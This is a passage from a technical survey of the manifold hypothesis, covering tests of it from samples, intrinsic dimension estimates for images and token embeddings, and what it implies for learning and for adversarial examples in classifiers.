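Any route on the surface must follow the tubes, so the shortest route between two points has almost exactly the required length. The small excess in step 2 makes up for shortcuts along the inside of the bends. For the star, three tubes are enough, and the surface looks like a thin, Y-shaped balloon.

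Joining all pairs of n points gives such a surface (n − 1)(n − 2)/2 handles, or about 1.8 billion for 60,000 points. The surface lies in its own three-dimensional space, so the theorem concerns the distances between data points and not their positions in pixel space. Even so, any finite table of distances is consistent, to within an arbitrarily small error, with the claim that the data lie on a smooth two-dimensional surface.

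### What the bounds exclude

The manifold hypothesis needs bounds on both volume and reach. A bound on volume alone would allow a circle of radius 0.000001 through each of the 60,000 MNIST images. A manifold may consist of separate pieces, so these circles form a one-dimensional manifold, and their total length is less than 0.4. But their reach is 0.000001, so even a weak bound on reach excludes them. A bound on reach alone is also insufficient, because a 784-dimensional space can contain an extremely long curve that never bends sharply or comes back near itself.

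Fefferman and colleagues quantify the joint effect of these bounds. For any r up to τ, they cover M with C·V/rᵈ balls of radius r, where C depends only on d. With r = 0.1, a 10-dimensional manifold needs about C·V × 10¹⁰ balls, while the unit ball in 784 dimensions needs at least 10⁷⁸⁴. If all the data lie within r of M, the number of data points that are all more than 4r apart can't exceed the number of balls covering M. The hypothesis with its bounds therefore means that realistic inputs come in a limited number of distinguishable kinds, far fewer than the pixels would allow.

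Stored 8-bit images have 256 possible brightness levels per pixel, so there are only finitely many images of a given size. The curve construction therefore applies to the full set of 10¹⁸⁸⁸ possible images of MNIST's size, including static, which makes it trivially true that stored images lie exactly on some smooth curve. The stored images also cannot make up a manifold of dimension 1 or more, because any such manifold has infinitely many points.

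Only the "near a manifold" version is informative here. Suppose that images with unlimited precision lie exactly on M. Rounding to the nearest level moves each pixel by at most 1/510 on a scale from 0 to 1, so a 784-pixel image moves by at most 28/510, or about 0.055. For a colour photograph with 150,528 values, the limit is about 0.76. Setting r to this limit allows for the rounding, and τ must be larger still for each stored image to have a unique nearest point on M.

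### Testing the hypothesis from samples

Nobody knows the true distribution of inputs, so any test of the manifold hypothesis has to work from samples. In *Sample Complexity of Testing the Manifold Hypothesis*, Narayanan and Mitter proved that if the dimension, volume and curvature are bounded, the number of samples that suffices to fit a nearly optimal manifold doesn't depend on the number of recorded coordinates, such as pixels. They then designed a test with Charles Fefferman.

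The test assumes that the samples are independent draws from one fixed distribution inside a ball of radius 1. The candidate manifolds are smooth (twice differentiable) and have no ends or edges, and τ is less than 1. The user chooses d, V, τ, ε and an acceptable chance of error α. With probability at least 1 − α, the test then gives a correct answer, which is one of these two:

- **Yes:** some manifold with volume at most CV and reach at least τ/C has a mean squared distance of at most Cε from the data.
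- **No:** no manifold with volume at most V/C and reach at least Cτ has a mean squared distance of ε/C or less.

C is a constant that depends only on d. At least one of the two answers is always true. When both are, the test may give either. Suppose C were 10 and a user asked about V = 100, τ = 0.01 and ε = 0.001. Neither answer would settle the question, because a "yes" would allow a manifold with volume 1,000 and reach 0.001, while a "no" would exclude only manifolds with volume up to 10 and reach of at least 0.1.

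The required number of samples is of the order of

[N ln⁴(N/ε) + ln(1/α)] / ε², where N = V × (1/τᵈ + 1/(ετ)^(d/2))

The formula doesn't include the number of pixels, but it has the intrinsic dimension d in the exponent. For a curve with V = 10, τ = 0.1 and ε = 0.01, it gives about 5 × 10¹⁰ samples. For d = 10 and V = 1, with the same τ and ε, it gives about 2 × 10²⁵. The bound on computing time is worse, because it is exponential in the product of the number of samples and V/τᵈ. For the curve, that is e raised to the power of a constant times roughly 10¹³. These worst-case guarantees hold for every distribution in the ball, so a particular dataset may need far fewer samples and far less computing time.

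Robinson, Dey and Chiang (2025), in *Token embeddings violate the manifold hypothesis*, object that Fefferman and colleagues never give the values of key constants such as C, which makes the test impossible to use in practice. The objection seems right, because without a value for C, nobody can tell which manifolds are consistent with either result of the test. The theorem is best read as a proof that the hypothesis is testable in principle, and that the number of samples needed depends on the shape of the data and not on the number of pixels. Robinson and colleagues offer a practical test that can reject the hypothesis but can never confirm it.

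Even if M exists, a specification has to describe it explicitly. *Statistical exploration of the Manifold Hypothesis* (2022) reports that the statistician Larry Wasserman concluded from worst-case results that estimating a manifold from noisy samples is "hopeless". Those results assume that the noise stays the same as the amount of data grows. The 2022 paper studies a model in which the number of measurements per sample grows much faster than the number of samples. In that model, principal component analysis, a standard method of compressing data, makes the noise away from the manifold vanish, so much better estimates may be possible.

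### Polynomial equations instead of volume and reach

The hypothesis could use a family of shapes other than the one defined by bounds on volume and reach. *Testing the Variety Hypothesis* (Lerario, Roos Hoefgeest and colleagues, 2025) uses real algebraic varieties. A variety is the set of points where every polynomial in some list equals zero. For example, xy = 0 gives a cross made of the two axes, and y(y² − 3x²) = 0 gives three lines through one point, which contain a sideways Y. Neither shape is a manifold, but varieties may have junctions, corners and other singular points, so data that branch can still satisfy this hypothesis.

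The variety hypothesis limits the dimension of the variety and the degree of the polynomials that define it, but not its reach. Limiting the degree does not keep the reach away from zero, even for smooth shapes. For any positive c, the curve xy = c is a smooth hyperbola of degree 2. The origin is at distance √(2c) from each of its two branches, so the reach shrinks towards zero as c does, while the degree stays the same.

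Lerario and colleagues prove that a test exists with much less slack than the constant C allowed. It distinguishes two cases, at least one of which always holds. Either some variety of degree at most 2D has a mean squared distance from the data below 1.5ε, or every variety of degree at most D has a mean squared distance above 0.5ε. As ε shrinks, the number of samples needed grows only like (1/ε²) × log(1/ε), whereas with earlier methods it would have grown like a power of 1/ε whose exponent increases with the dimension.

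However, the theorem's proof shows that an algorithm exists without supplying a practical one. The constants again have no stated values, and this time they depend on the number of coordinates as well as on the dimension and degree.

That dependence could be severe, because a low degree excludes little when there are many pixels. The equation p² = p has only the solutions 0 and 1. Imposing it on 783 of the 784 pixels and leaving the last one free gives a one-dimensional variety, defined by polynomials of degree 2 and made of 2⁷⁸³ parallel lines. This variety passes through every image that uses only pure black and pure white, including static. With polynomials of degree 256, a similar variety passes through every possible 8-bit image.

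A successor paper, *Testing Algebraic Complete Intersections* (Tamai, 2026), supplies the missing algorithm, but only for smooth varieties (those without singular points) that need as few equations as their dimension permits. For a ten-dimensional variety in the space of 784-pixel images, that is 774 equations. Besides dimension and degree, the paper limits the *condition number*, which becomes large when a small change to the equations would create a singular point. For xy = c, it grows without limit as c approaches zero. Bounding the condition number keeps the reach away from zero, so the family excludes both the Y and hyperbolas that nearly form a cross.

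The condition number also makes the test computable. Finding the distance from an image to a variety is a hard optimisation problem, but it is easy to substitute the image into the variety's equations and measure how far the results are from zero. Tamai proves that, when the condition number is bounded, a small error in the equations guarantees a small distance. The algorithm can therefore search for polynomials that nearly vanish on the samples. If it finds a suitable variety, it returns the equations, which can at least be written into a specification.

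The drawback is that the sample bound again depends on the number of pixels. With everything else fixed, it grows like n^(D + 1), where n is the number of pixels and D is the degree of the equations. For 784 pixels and equations of degree 2, that factor alone is about 480 million, roughly 8,000 times the number of training images in MNIST.

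## Do real data lie on manifolds?

Nobody can run Fefferman and colleagues' general test on real data because its constants are unknown. Researchers get most of the evidence from a narrower measurement, estimating the intrinsic dimension d from the distances between samples.

### Counting neighbours

Scatter points evenly over a flat region, pick one, and count how many others lie within a distance r of it. On a line, doubling r doubles the count. On a sheet it multiplies the count by four, and in d dimensions by 2ᵈ. The count N is therefore proportional to rᵈ, which means that d is the slope of a graph of log N against log r. Two radii are enough for an estimate:

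d ≈ log(N₂/N₁) / log(r₂/r₁)

As an example, take a very long ribbon that is 1 cm wide, with 1,000 points on each square centimetre. Around a point on its centre line, the expected counts are:

| Radii | Points within each radius | Growth | Estimated d |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 and 0.2 cm | 31 and 126 | about 4 times | 2 |
| 4 and 8 cm | 7,979 and 15,990 | about 2 times | 1 |

Both answers are reasonable. The ribbon is a surface, but over several centimetres its width hardly matters. Mathematically, the dimension is the slope as r shrinks to zero, so the ribbon has dimension 2. But real samples have gaps between them, so an estimator can only measure the slope at distances large enough to include neighbours.

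Most of the common estimators refine this idea. The maximum-likelihood method (MLE) uses the distances from each point to its k nearest neighbours, and TwoNN uses only the nearest two. Local PCA instead counts the directions in which a point's neighbours vary appreciably.

All of these methods get harder to use as d grows. On a line, the radius that contains 20 neighbours is twice the radius that contains 10, but it is only 7% larger in 10 dimensions and 0.7% larger in 100. When d is large, a small error in the distances therefore causes a large error in the estimate of d.

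### How far the estimators disagree

*A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (Bi and Lafaye De Micheaux, 2025) tested eight estimators on shapes of known dimension. With 500 points from a 20-dimensional sphere, three estimators averaged between 19.8 and 20.7, while the other five, including MLE and TwoNN, averaged between 12.9 and 15.9. With so few points, the nearest neighbours are far away, so a neighbourhood that contains them is too large to be nearly flat.

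Noise tends to raise the estimates because it spreads the points in every direction. A larger neighbourhood reduces the effect of noise but includes more of the shape's curvature. Collecting more samples did not solve the problem in the survey's noisy experiments.

On real data the disagreement is much larger. These are some of the survey's results:

| Data | Recorded values | Expected d | TwoNN | MLE | Local PCA | CA-PCA |
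|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pictures of one sculpted face | 4,096 | 3 | 3.49 | 4.34 | 10.05 | 25.71 |
| MNIST images of the digit 1 | 784 | 8 to 11 | 12.98 | 8.97 | 15.41 | 84.66 |
| Recordings of spoken letters | 616 | 16 to 22 | 9.11 | 14.29 | 34.44 | 54.22 |

CA-PCA is a version of local PCA that corrects for curvature. Bi and Lafaye De Micheaux recommend CA-PCA and TwoNN as defaults, but for the digit 1 the CA-PCA estimate is more than six times as large as the TwoNN estimate. They suggest a third method, DanCo, as a tie-breaker, but when they ran it on the real datasets, its estimates were often close to the number of recorded coordinates.

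The face pictures are the best check, because only the camera's position (two numbers) and the lighting (one number) vary. CA-PCA's estimate for them is clearly too high. For the digits and the spoken letters, the expected values are earlier estimates, so matching them is only weak evidence of accuracy.

Such disagreement could mean that the data don't lie on a manifold or that the estimators are biased. *HomID* (Das, Iosue and Albert, 2026) tested the estimators on data known to lie on manifolds, sampled from five families of shapes that look the same from every point but, unlike a sphere, bend by different amounts in different directions. TwoNN and local PCA had average errors of about 12%. The correlation integral, the worst of the six methods on most of the shapes, was off by 75%. DanCo's error was below 20% on four families, but on the fifth its estimate was more than six times the true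 dimension.

The methods almost always did worse on these shapes than on spheres of matching dimensions. One family was an exception, and Das and colleagues do not yet know why. Their data are all synthetic, so the errors may differ in size on images. But the experiment shows that estimators can disagree widely even when the data lie on a manifold, so disagreement alone is not evidence against the manifold hypothesis.

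### Estimates for images

The best-known figures for images come from Pope, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning*. They used MLE with 3 to 20 neighbours and estimated intrinsic dimensions of 7 to 13 for MNIST, 13 to 26 for CIFAR-10 and 26 to 43 for ImageNet, whose images each have 150,528 recorded values.

The method was checked on pictures from BigGAN, a generative model that turns a list of random numbers into a picture. When only 10 of the numbers varied, the set of pictures could have at most 10 dimensions, and the estimate settled near 10.

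The method does much worse when more numbers vary. In *Verifying the Union of Manifolds Hypothesis for Image Data*, Brown, Caterini and colleagues (2022) generated 64,000 pictures of golden retrievers from 120 random numbers each, and MLE estimated their dimension as 22. The true dimension is at most 120 and could be lower, but 22 looks like a severe underestimate. When only one number varied, the estimate was 3 after rounding up, although the true dimension was at most 1.

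Later estimates for MNIST are far higher. They rely on diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from images. If an image lies slightly off the manifold, the model's corrections point back towards the manifold, at right angles to its surface. Subtracting the number of independent correction directions from 784, the number of pixels in each image, gives the manifold's dimension.

With this approach, *Hardness of Learning Neural Networks under the Manifold Hypothesis* (2024) reports values from 66 for the digit 1 to 120 for the digit 2. *Intrinsic Dimension Estimation for Radio Galaxy Zoo using Diffusion Models* (2025) cites an earlier study that also found 66 for the digit 1 but found 152 for the digit 9, compared with 104 in the 2024 paper. The 2025 paper adds that later work showed the MLE figures to be severe underestimates.

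The newer estimates are also imperfect, because they describe what a trained model has learned, which may differ from the data. *Energy Matching* (2025) also points out that diffusion models do not learn the corrections at zero noise, on the manifold itself, so the estimates become unreliable there.

MNIST digits therefore seem to have between about ten and 150 dimensions. Even 150 is less than a fifth of the number of pixels (784), but where the dimension falls in this range matters for a specification. Ignoring constants, it takes about 10¹³ balls of radius 0.1 to cover a 13-dimensional manifold and 10¹⁰⁰ to cover a 100-dimensional one. Both numbers are far larger than MNIST's 60,000 training images.

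### What the estimates measure

The estimates can fail even to rank datasets correctly, as Schulte and Rügamer (2026) show in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*. A layer with a finite Lipschitz constant cannot increase the dimension of its input data. For example, it cannot turn a line into a sheet. Yet the estimated dimension usually rises in a network's early layers. It did so in ResNet-34, an image classifier, even when Schulte and Rügamer measured each class separately.

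For example, if a layer stretches the ribbon sideways a hundredfold, the ribbon's dimension is still 2, but the estimate at radii of 4 and 8 cm rises from 1 to 2. Schulte and Rügamer found that in real networks the estimates closely follow how evenly the data's variance is spread over directions.

An estimate of 13 is thus best read as meaning that the images vary noticeably in about 13 directions at the distance between samples. They may vary slightly in many more. A proof has to cover those directions too, because adversarial examples show that a slight change in the input may change the network's answer.

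### A test on token embeddings

Estimating a dataset's dimension presupposes that it has one. Robinson and colleagues instead tested whether the data look like a manifold at all. Their data were the token embeddings of four open language models (GPT-2, Llemma 7B, Mistral 7B and Pythia 6.9B). Tokens are the words or pieces of words into which a model splits text, and an embedding is the vector that represents a token.

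For each token, they counted the other tokens within a growing radius and plotted the counts on logarithmic axes. On a manifold, the graph should be close to a straight line as long as the radius stays below the reach. They tested three null hypotheses, each of which stands unless the data contradict it:

- **Manifold:** the token's surroundings are a manifold without edges and with a given reach. A significant change in slope, up or down, rejects this.
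- **Fibre bundle, small radii:** the surroundings may also be like the ribbon, whose slope falls from 2 to 1 as the radius grows. Only a significant rise in slope rejects this.
- **Fibre bundle, larger radii:** the same condition, tested further out.

A slope can rise where a thin part of the data joins a thicker one. For example, if the data were shaped like a pin stuck in a cushion, a point near the pin's head would have neighbours only on the pin until the radius was large enough to reach the cushion.

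Robinson and colleagues rejected a hypothesis when the p-value, the probability of so large a change in slope arising by chance, was below 0.001. The table gives the number of tokens at which they did so:

| Model | Tokens | Manifold rejected | Fibre bundle rejected, small radii | Fibre bundle rejected, larger radii |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 50,257 | 68 | 12 | 7 |
| Llemma 7B | 32,016 | 33 | 0 | 1 |
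| Mistral 7B | 32,016 | 40 | 1 | 2 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 50,254 | 54 | 0 | 0 |

The manifold rejections make up only about 0.1% of each vocabulary, roughly the share that a threshold of 0.001 would reject by chance without correction for multiple testing (about 50 tokens in GPT-2 and 32 in Mistral). Robinson and colleagues say that their p-values account for multiple testing, and the counts mean little unless that correction works. The smallest p-values, which range from 5 × 10⁻⁹ to 3 × 10⁻⁷, are more convincing. Even without correction, chance would produce one that small among so many tokens at most about 1% of the time. Each model therefore probably has at least one irregular token, but the number is less certain.

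A rejection means that the space near the token either has a singular point, such as a junction or a sharp tip, or bends more sharply than the assumed reach allows, and the test can't distinguish the two. Robinson and colleagues chose the reach by inspecting graphs for a random sample of tokens. They acknowledge that the true value may be smaller, in which case a manifold could still fit, but only a sharply curved one. The other 99.9% of tokens are not evidence for the hypothesis, because failing to reject it is uninformative.

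The question itself is also problematic for token embeddings. Schulte and Rügamer point out that a vocabulary is finite, so the set of embeddings has dimension zero. Strictly speaking, a finite set of separate points is a manifold, but not a useful one. The test makes sense only if the tokens are treated as samples from some continuous space, and the points between tokens never occur in text.

Robinson and colleagues also argue that the local dimension varies too much for a single manifold. In Mistral, the middle half of the small-radius estimates runs from 9 to 220. This is weaker evidence than the rejections because such estimates are unreliable. In Llemma, for example, the typical estimate is 4,096, the same as the number of coordinates. An estimate that high means that the number of tokens within the radius doubles when the radius grows by 0.02%, and 32,016 tokens are hardly enough to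 measure that.

If the irregular tokens are real, a specification that excludes them could leave out many ordinary passages. If they made up 0.1% of the tokens in ordinary text, a 1,000-token passage would have a 63% chance of containing at least one. Robinson and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions, irregularities carry through to a model's output, and they predict less stable answers to prompts that contain such tokens. They have not yet tested this prediction.

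### Several manifolds, or pieces joined together

For images, Brown and colleagues propose a weaker hypothesis, that the data lie on several separate manifolds of different dimensions. A manifold in the usual sense has the same dimension everywhere, but it probably takes more numbers to describe a handwritten 8 than a 1. One can also gradually reshape any 2 into any other 2, but the shapes halfway between a 2 and an 8 are likely to be neither digit.

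Brown and colleagues' evidence that the pieces are separate is indirect. A generative model that continuously transforms one connected cloud of random numbers can't produce disconnected data, so it has to generate some images that fall between the pieces. They therefore compared one model trained on a whole dataset with a set of models trained on one class each, using the same total computing. They scored the generated images by how much they differ statistically from real ones, so lower scores are better.

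With one type of model, splitting by class improved the score from 19.1 to 13.5 on MNIST and from 146.7 to 133.3 on CIFAR-10. Splitting the images at random made the score worse on both, which suggests that the extra parameters did not cause the improvement. On CIFAR-100, the class split did much worse than the single model (209.9 against 145.0), perhaps because each class has only 500 training images. On SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, the class split did no better than a random split with this type of model, but it did better with another type.

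Brown and colleagues consider disconnected data the simplest explanation. But classes joined by thin bridges that contain very few images would also be hard for a generator to learn. The difference matters for verification because a network has to change its answer somewhere along a bridge, but it could change its answer in a gap, where there are no realistic inputs.

The evidence that classes differ in dimension is somewhat better. Brown and colleagues found that MLE estimates varied widely between classes in every dataset they tried except SVHN, and much less between random subsamples of one class. Estimates from diffusion models also differ between MNIST digits. Since the two methods work differently, the variation is probably real, even if the estimated values are wrong. It has been hard to exploit, however. Giving each class's generator its own estimated dimension did not improve the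 images on real datasets, and helped only on synthetic data whose true dimensions were far apart.

A *stratified space* consists of manifolds of various dimensions that may meet. The letter Y, which separate manifolds still can't describe, is a stratified space made of three open arms and a junction point. Jones and Lanners give the example of a line joined to a sphere. The zero sets of polynomials that Lerario and colleagues proposed are also stratified spaces.

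This is the most plausible of the geometric descriptions, but it has the least direct evidence. Brown and colleagues consider it realistic that dimension varies within a connected piece, but leave the question to future work. They also suspect that images of 1s and 7s lie on the same connected piece. Three-dimensional plots of Mistral's embeddings appear to show sharp tips and pinched necks, but reducing 4,096 coordinates to three can create such features. Jones and Lanners do not measure how often real data branch.

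They support the "low-dimensional" half of the hypothesis with an example: changing the background colour of a natural image gives another natural image, but changing pixels at random just adds noise. They base their methods on how heat would spread through the data, which they can compute without assuming a manifold.

### Dimension without the other limits

The evidence for images supports only one of the five limits in the formal hypothesis, the limit on dimension, at least at the distances between samples. The evidence doesn't support a single dimension for a whole dataset, so M should at least be a union of manifolds whose dimensions can differ.

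A set can fill a tiny part of pixel space and still have full dimension. In 784 dimensions, for example, a ball of radius 0.1 fills only 10⁻⁷⁸⁴ of a ball of radius 1, so a random point will practically never land in it. A popular argument for low dimension, which Pope and colleagues repeat, is that random pixels hardly ever form a meaningful picture. This shows only that realistic images fill a tiny part of pixel space, not that they have low dimension.

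Photographs may have full dimension at the smallest scale, because sensor noise can change each pixel separately and the same photograph with slightly different noise is just as realistic. If so, the allowed distance r from the manifold must be large enough to include these variations, as with rounding, but none of these estimators measures r.

They don't measure volume or reach either. The token test uses an assumed reach, and a rejection may only mean that this value was too large. The share of inputs left out is even harder to learn from these datasets. MNIST contains digits that somebody selected, scaled and centred, so it cannot show how often a network in use will receive a smudge, a letter or a blank page. A specification needs all five numbers and a description of M, but so far researchers have only a rough range for one of the numbers.

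## If data do lie on a manifold, what follows for learning and robustness?

If realistic inputs lie on a low-dimensional manifold M, a finite set of samples can in principle establish that a network is correct on all realistic inputs. But this requires strong conditions, and the result may not extend to inputs just off M, where most adversarial examples seem to be.

### Covering the manifold with samples

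A square of side 1 divides into 10² = 100 cells of side 0.1, and a d-dimensional cube of side 1 divides into 10ᵈ. The space of 784-pixel images therefore has 10⁷⁸⁴ cells, too many for any dataset to put a sample in each. But if all realistic images lie on a flat square of side 1 inside pixel space, 100 well-placed samples are enough to put one in each cell of that square, however many pixels the images have.

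To get from these samples to a claim about the whole of M, three conditions must hold for some distance η:

1. Every point of M is within η of a correctly labelled sample.
2. Any two points of M with different true labels are more than η apart.
3. The network has Lipschitz constant L, and at every sample the right class beats the runner-up by more than √2 × L × η.

Any point x on M has a sample within η of it (condition 1), and that sample has the same true label as x (condition 2). Moving from the sample to x changes the margin by at most √2 × L × η, so the network gives both points the same label (condition 3). The network is therefore right at x, and since x could be any point on M, it is right everywhere on M.

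Two points in the same cell of the square are at most 0.14 apart. If L = 1, the classes must be more than 0.14 apart and the margins must exceed 0.2. Random samples don't fall evenly across the cells, so it takes about 520 draws on average to get at least one sample in each of the 100 cells, if each cell is equally likely.

Condition 1 soon requires too many samples as d grows. MNIST's 60,000 training images could fill the cells of a 4-dimensional cube but not those of a 5-dimensional one, and the lowest estimates of MNIST's dimension are about 7. The condition is also hard to check, because the samples don't show which parts of M they missed. *Hardness of Learning Neural Networks under the Manifold Hypothesis* uses a weaker version, in which all but a fraction δ of the inputs have a sample nearby. Fresh data can provide an estimate of δ.

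Condition 2 fails wherever two classes lie on the same connected piece of M, as 1s and 7s may. The argument then works only away from the border between the classes, unless either answer counts as correct at the border.

### Learning can still be hard

The covering argument starts from a trained network, so it doesn't show that an algorithm can find a good one. *Hardness of Learning Neural Networks under the Manifold Hypothesis*, by Kiani, Wang and Weber, proves that low dimension and limited curvature don't guarantee this.

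The hard case is a curve, so d = 1. It lies inside an n-dimensional cube, where each coordinate is between 0 and 1, and winds past exponentially many of the cube's corners, changing one coordinate at a time. The labels come from a parity function, which depends on whether an odd number of the coordinates in a secretly chosen subset equal 1. A ReLU network with one hidden layer, of width proportional to n, can represent this function closely enough. But two different parity functions agree on exactly half of the corners, so a guess that gets a single coordinate of the subset wrong is right only half the time, and its accuracy doesn't show that it is close.

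Statistical-query algorithms, such as gradient descent, learn from estimates of averages over the data. The theorem shows that if the curve's reach grows no faster than nᵅ, for some α below ½, any such algorithm needs a number of queries that is exponential in a power of n. Constants aside, the curve passes through 2 to the power n^(1 − 2α) regions of the cube. For n = 784, that is about 10²³⁶ regions when the reach stays constant and 268 million when α = ¼. A companion theorem extends the result to every efficient algorithm if certain cryptographic functions are secure.

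The curve has no limit on its length, and limiting the volume is what restores learnability. Kiani and colleagues prove that networks of constant depth, with width and weights polynomial in n, are learnable in polynomial time if d is fixed and polynomially many samples cover nearly all of the manifold. This holds in several cases:

- The volume grows only polynomially with n, and the manifold is reasonably regular.
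- The manifold curves like a sphere, with Ricci curvature (a measure of how fast volumes grow) above a fixed positive number, which limits its diameter.
- The reach grows faster than √n. The cube's diagonal is only √n long, so a manifold of this kind must be almost flat.

The manifold may also consist of separate pieces, if there aren't too many. The question is open when the reach grows exactly like √n.

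The polynomial guarantee is weak. The proof uses a worst-case Lipschitz bound, which for one hidden layer grows in proportion to n, so the samples must be n times denser in each of d directions. With n = 784 and d = 10, this alone multiplies the number of samples required by about 10²⁹. The guarantee also covers only the average error, so the learned network can still be badly wrong on a small set of inputs. Because dimension varies between classes in real datasets, Kiani and colleagues suspect that real data fall in a middle regime that neither theorem covers.

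### A weight that training never changes

Even perfect learning on M leaves the network's behaviour off M undetermined. A simple example has two training points on the horizontal axis, (1, 0) with label +1 and (−1, 0) with label −1. The classifier predicts the sign of f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂.

Training with the usual logistic loss, log(1 + e^(−y f(x))) for a point with label y, changes each weight in proportion to this derivative:

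∂loss/∂wⱼ = −y xⱼ / (1 + e^(y f(x)))

Both points have x₂ = 0, so the derivative with respect to w₂ is always zero. Gradient descent increases w₁ and leaves w₂ at its random initial value.

Suppose that w₂ started at 5 and training has brought w₁ to 1. The classifier labels both points correctly, along with every other point on the axis if the true label there is the sign of x₁. Starting from (1, 0) and moving along the axis, the input must travel a distance of 1, to (0, 0), before f reaches 0. Moving off the axis, it only has to travel 0.2, to (1, −0.2), where f = 1 − 5 × 0.2 = 0. Moving any further in that direction makes f negative and changes the predicted label. This move leaves x₁ unchanged, so it doesn't make the input more like the other class.

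More training helps, but slowly. The distance off the axis would be 2 at w₁ = 10, but by then the derivative for w₁ has shrunk to about 0.00005. Raising w₁ from 10 to 11 takes about 38,000 steps at a learning rate of 1.

The result of the covering argument depends on which Lipschitz constant is used. Along the axis, f has constant 1, which is enough for a proof about the data line. Over the whole plane, its constant is √26, or about 5.1. Dividing f(1, 0) = 1 by 5.1 gives 0.196, the true distance from (1, 0) to the nearest error in any direction.

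Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023) prove a general version in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*. Their network has n inputs, m hidden ReLUs and one output, and its training data lie in a flat subspace that leaves ℓ directions unused. Training adjusts only the first layer, whose weights start at standard random values. As in the example, training never changes the parts of those weights that point in the ℓ unused directions.

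At any input x₀ in the subspace, with k active ReLUs, the slope of the output in the unused directions is then at least √(kℓ / 2mn), with probability at least 1 − e^(−ℓ/16). Lower-dimensional data make ℓ larger, which raises this lower bound on the slope.

A steep slope doesn't by itself prove that an adversarial example exists, so a further theorem supplies one. If ℓ ≥ 32(m − 1) log(m²n), then with high probability a move at right angles to the data, of length at most

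8√2 × |f(x₀)| × (m/k′) × √(n/ℓ),

changes the answer. Here k′ counts the active ReLUs that push the output away from its current sign. Apart from its sign and length, the move is the same for every input.

The condition on ℓ is severe, allowing at most three hidden ReLUs for 784-pixel images and about 200 for photographs with 150,528 values. The constants are also loose. If a quarter of the ReLUs count towards k′ and the output is 1, the formula allows a move of about 45, while a 784-pixel input with values around 1 has length about 28. The theorem therefore shows how the vulnerability grows with dimension but doesn't give a usable estimate for a particular network. Melamed and colleagues describe the condition on ℓ as a limitation of their proof technique, and they saw the same effect in experiments with deeper networks.

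The explanation suggests two remedies, starting the first layer's weights closer to zero and using L₂ regularisation, a penalty on large weights that shrinks every weight a little at each step, including those the data don't affect. On MNIST images projected to 32 dimensions, smaller starting weights increased the distance to the nearest adversarial example that the attack found off the subspace, but barely changed the distance within it.

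Whether any of this carries over to curved manifolds is an open problem. A circle has dimension 1 but spans the plane, so data spread around it train both weights. However, real images do have some directions that are exactly unused. In collections of handwritten characters, certain background pixels are always black. If black is stored as zero, the data don't train the first-layer weights attached to those pixels, just as they don't train w₂.

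### Do adversarial examples leave the manifold?

Researchers disagreed about this for years, and their experiments gave different answers partly because they used very different manifolds.

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, built a dataset whose manifold is known exactly. Its points lie on two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radius 1 and radius 1.3, and the network classifies each point by sphere. After training on 50 million points, a ReLU network made no errors on 20 million new ones. Yet an attack restricted to the sphere found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from random points on the inner sphere. The closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart, so the samples were far from covering it.

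They also proved that such errors are unavoidable unless the network is almost perfect. If a model of any kind is right on a share p of the inner sphere, the average distance to its nearest error is at most about

Φ⁻¹(p) / √n,

where Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations below which a share p of a normal distribution lies. For n = 500 this gives 0.10 when 1% of points are misclassified, and only 0.23 when one in 10 million is.

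This result depends on high dimension, however, and the spheres have 499 of the 500 possible dimensions. On a 10-dimensional sphere, the same 1% error rate would allow an average distance of about 0.7. In the experiment, the attack found no errors when n was below 100. The errors were avoidable even at n = 500, because a network that squares its hidden values learned the task perfectly from the full stream of data. When trained on only a million points, that network still made no errors on 20 million test points, but most of the 500 coefficients that determine its boundary were outside the correct range.

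*A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) then gave a method that separates the spheres almost perfectly, even under attack, from a modest amount of data. It works because in high dimensions two random points on a sphere of radius r are nearly always about r√2 apart, which is 1.41 for the inner sphere and 1.84 for the outer one. The textbook-length *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) concludes that sphere bounds alone probably don't explain practical adversarial examples, since real images aren't spread evenly over a sphere.

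Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, used a manifold with far fewer dimensions. They generated images of the letters A to J from 1,000 fonts, shifting, shearing, scaling and rotating each one, so a few known numbers determine each image. They then ran an ordinary attack, which could change each pixel by up to 0.3, and looked for the nearest point on the manifold to each adversarial example. That point was almost always the original image, which means the attack's changes were nearly perpendicular to the manifold.

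Stutz and colleagues also ran an attack that changed only the numbers from which the image is generated, which keeps the image on the manifold. This attack also succeeded, but its adversarial examples were much harder to find. It succeeded less often when the network had more training images and a lower test error. Without adversarial training, the success of the ordinary attack barely depended on the test error. They conclude that on-manifold adversarial examples are ordinary generalisation errors, which more data will reduce, and that off-manifold ones are a separate problem.

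This is more consistent with the spheres than it first appears. Only one direction leads off a 499-dimensional sphere in 500 dimensions, so there is hardly any room for errors off the sphere, but a 20-dimensional image manifold in 784 dimensions leaves 764 directions unconstrained.

### The dimpled manifold model

*The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel, 2021) proposes a model of how training produces off-manifold errors. In this model, the decision boundary, which is the surface where the network's answer changes, first moves close to the image manifold and lies along it like a sheet. Training then pushes shallow dimples into the sheet, so that it passes just below the images of one class and just above those of the other. Shallow dimples are enough because the network's output changes steeply at right angles to the manifold.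 As a result, every image is very close to the boundary.

To test the model on real images, they approximated the manifold with an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image to k numbers and reconstructs it. They compared an unrestricted attack with one confined to the approximate manifold, and measured how much of the unrestricted attack's effect came from its on-manifold part. Attacks confined to directions off the manifold had to move an image only 1% to 3% farther than unrestricted ones to succeed.

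These figures need a baseline. Most directions in pixel space lead off a low-dimensional manifold, so a network that ignored the manifold and was equally sensitive in every direction would also be easiest to fool off it. If such a network is roughly linear near the image, an on-manifold attack needs √(n/k) times the unrestricted distance, and the on-manifold part supplies a share k/n of the effect:

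| Dataset | k and n | On-manifold distance, as a multiple | Baseline √(n/k) | On-manifold share of effect | Baseline k/n |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 16 of 784 | 3.6 | 7.0 | 8% | 2% |
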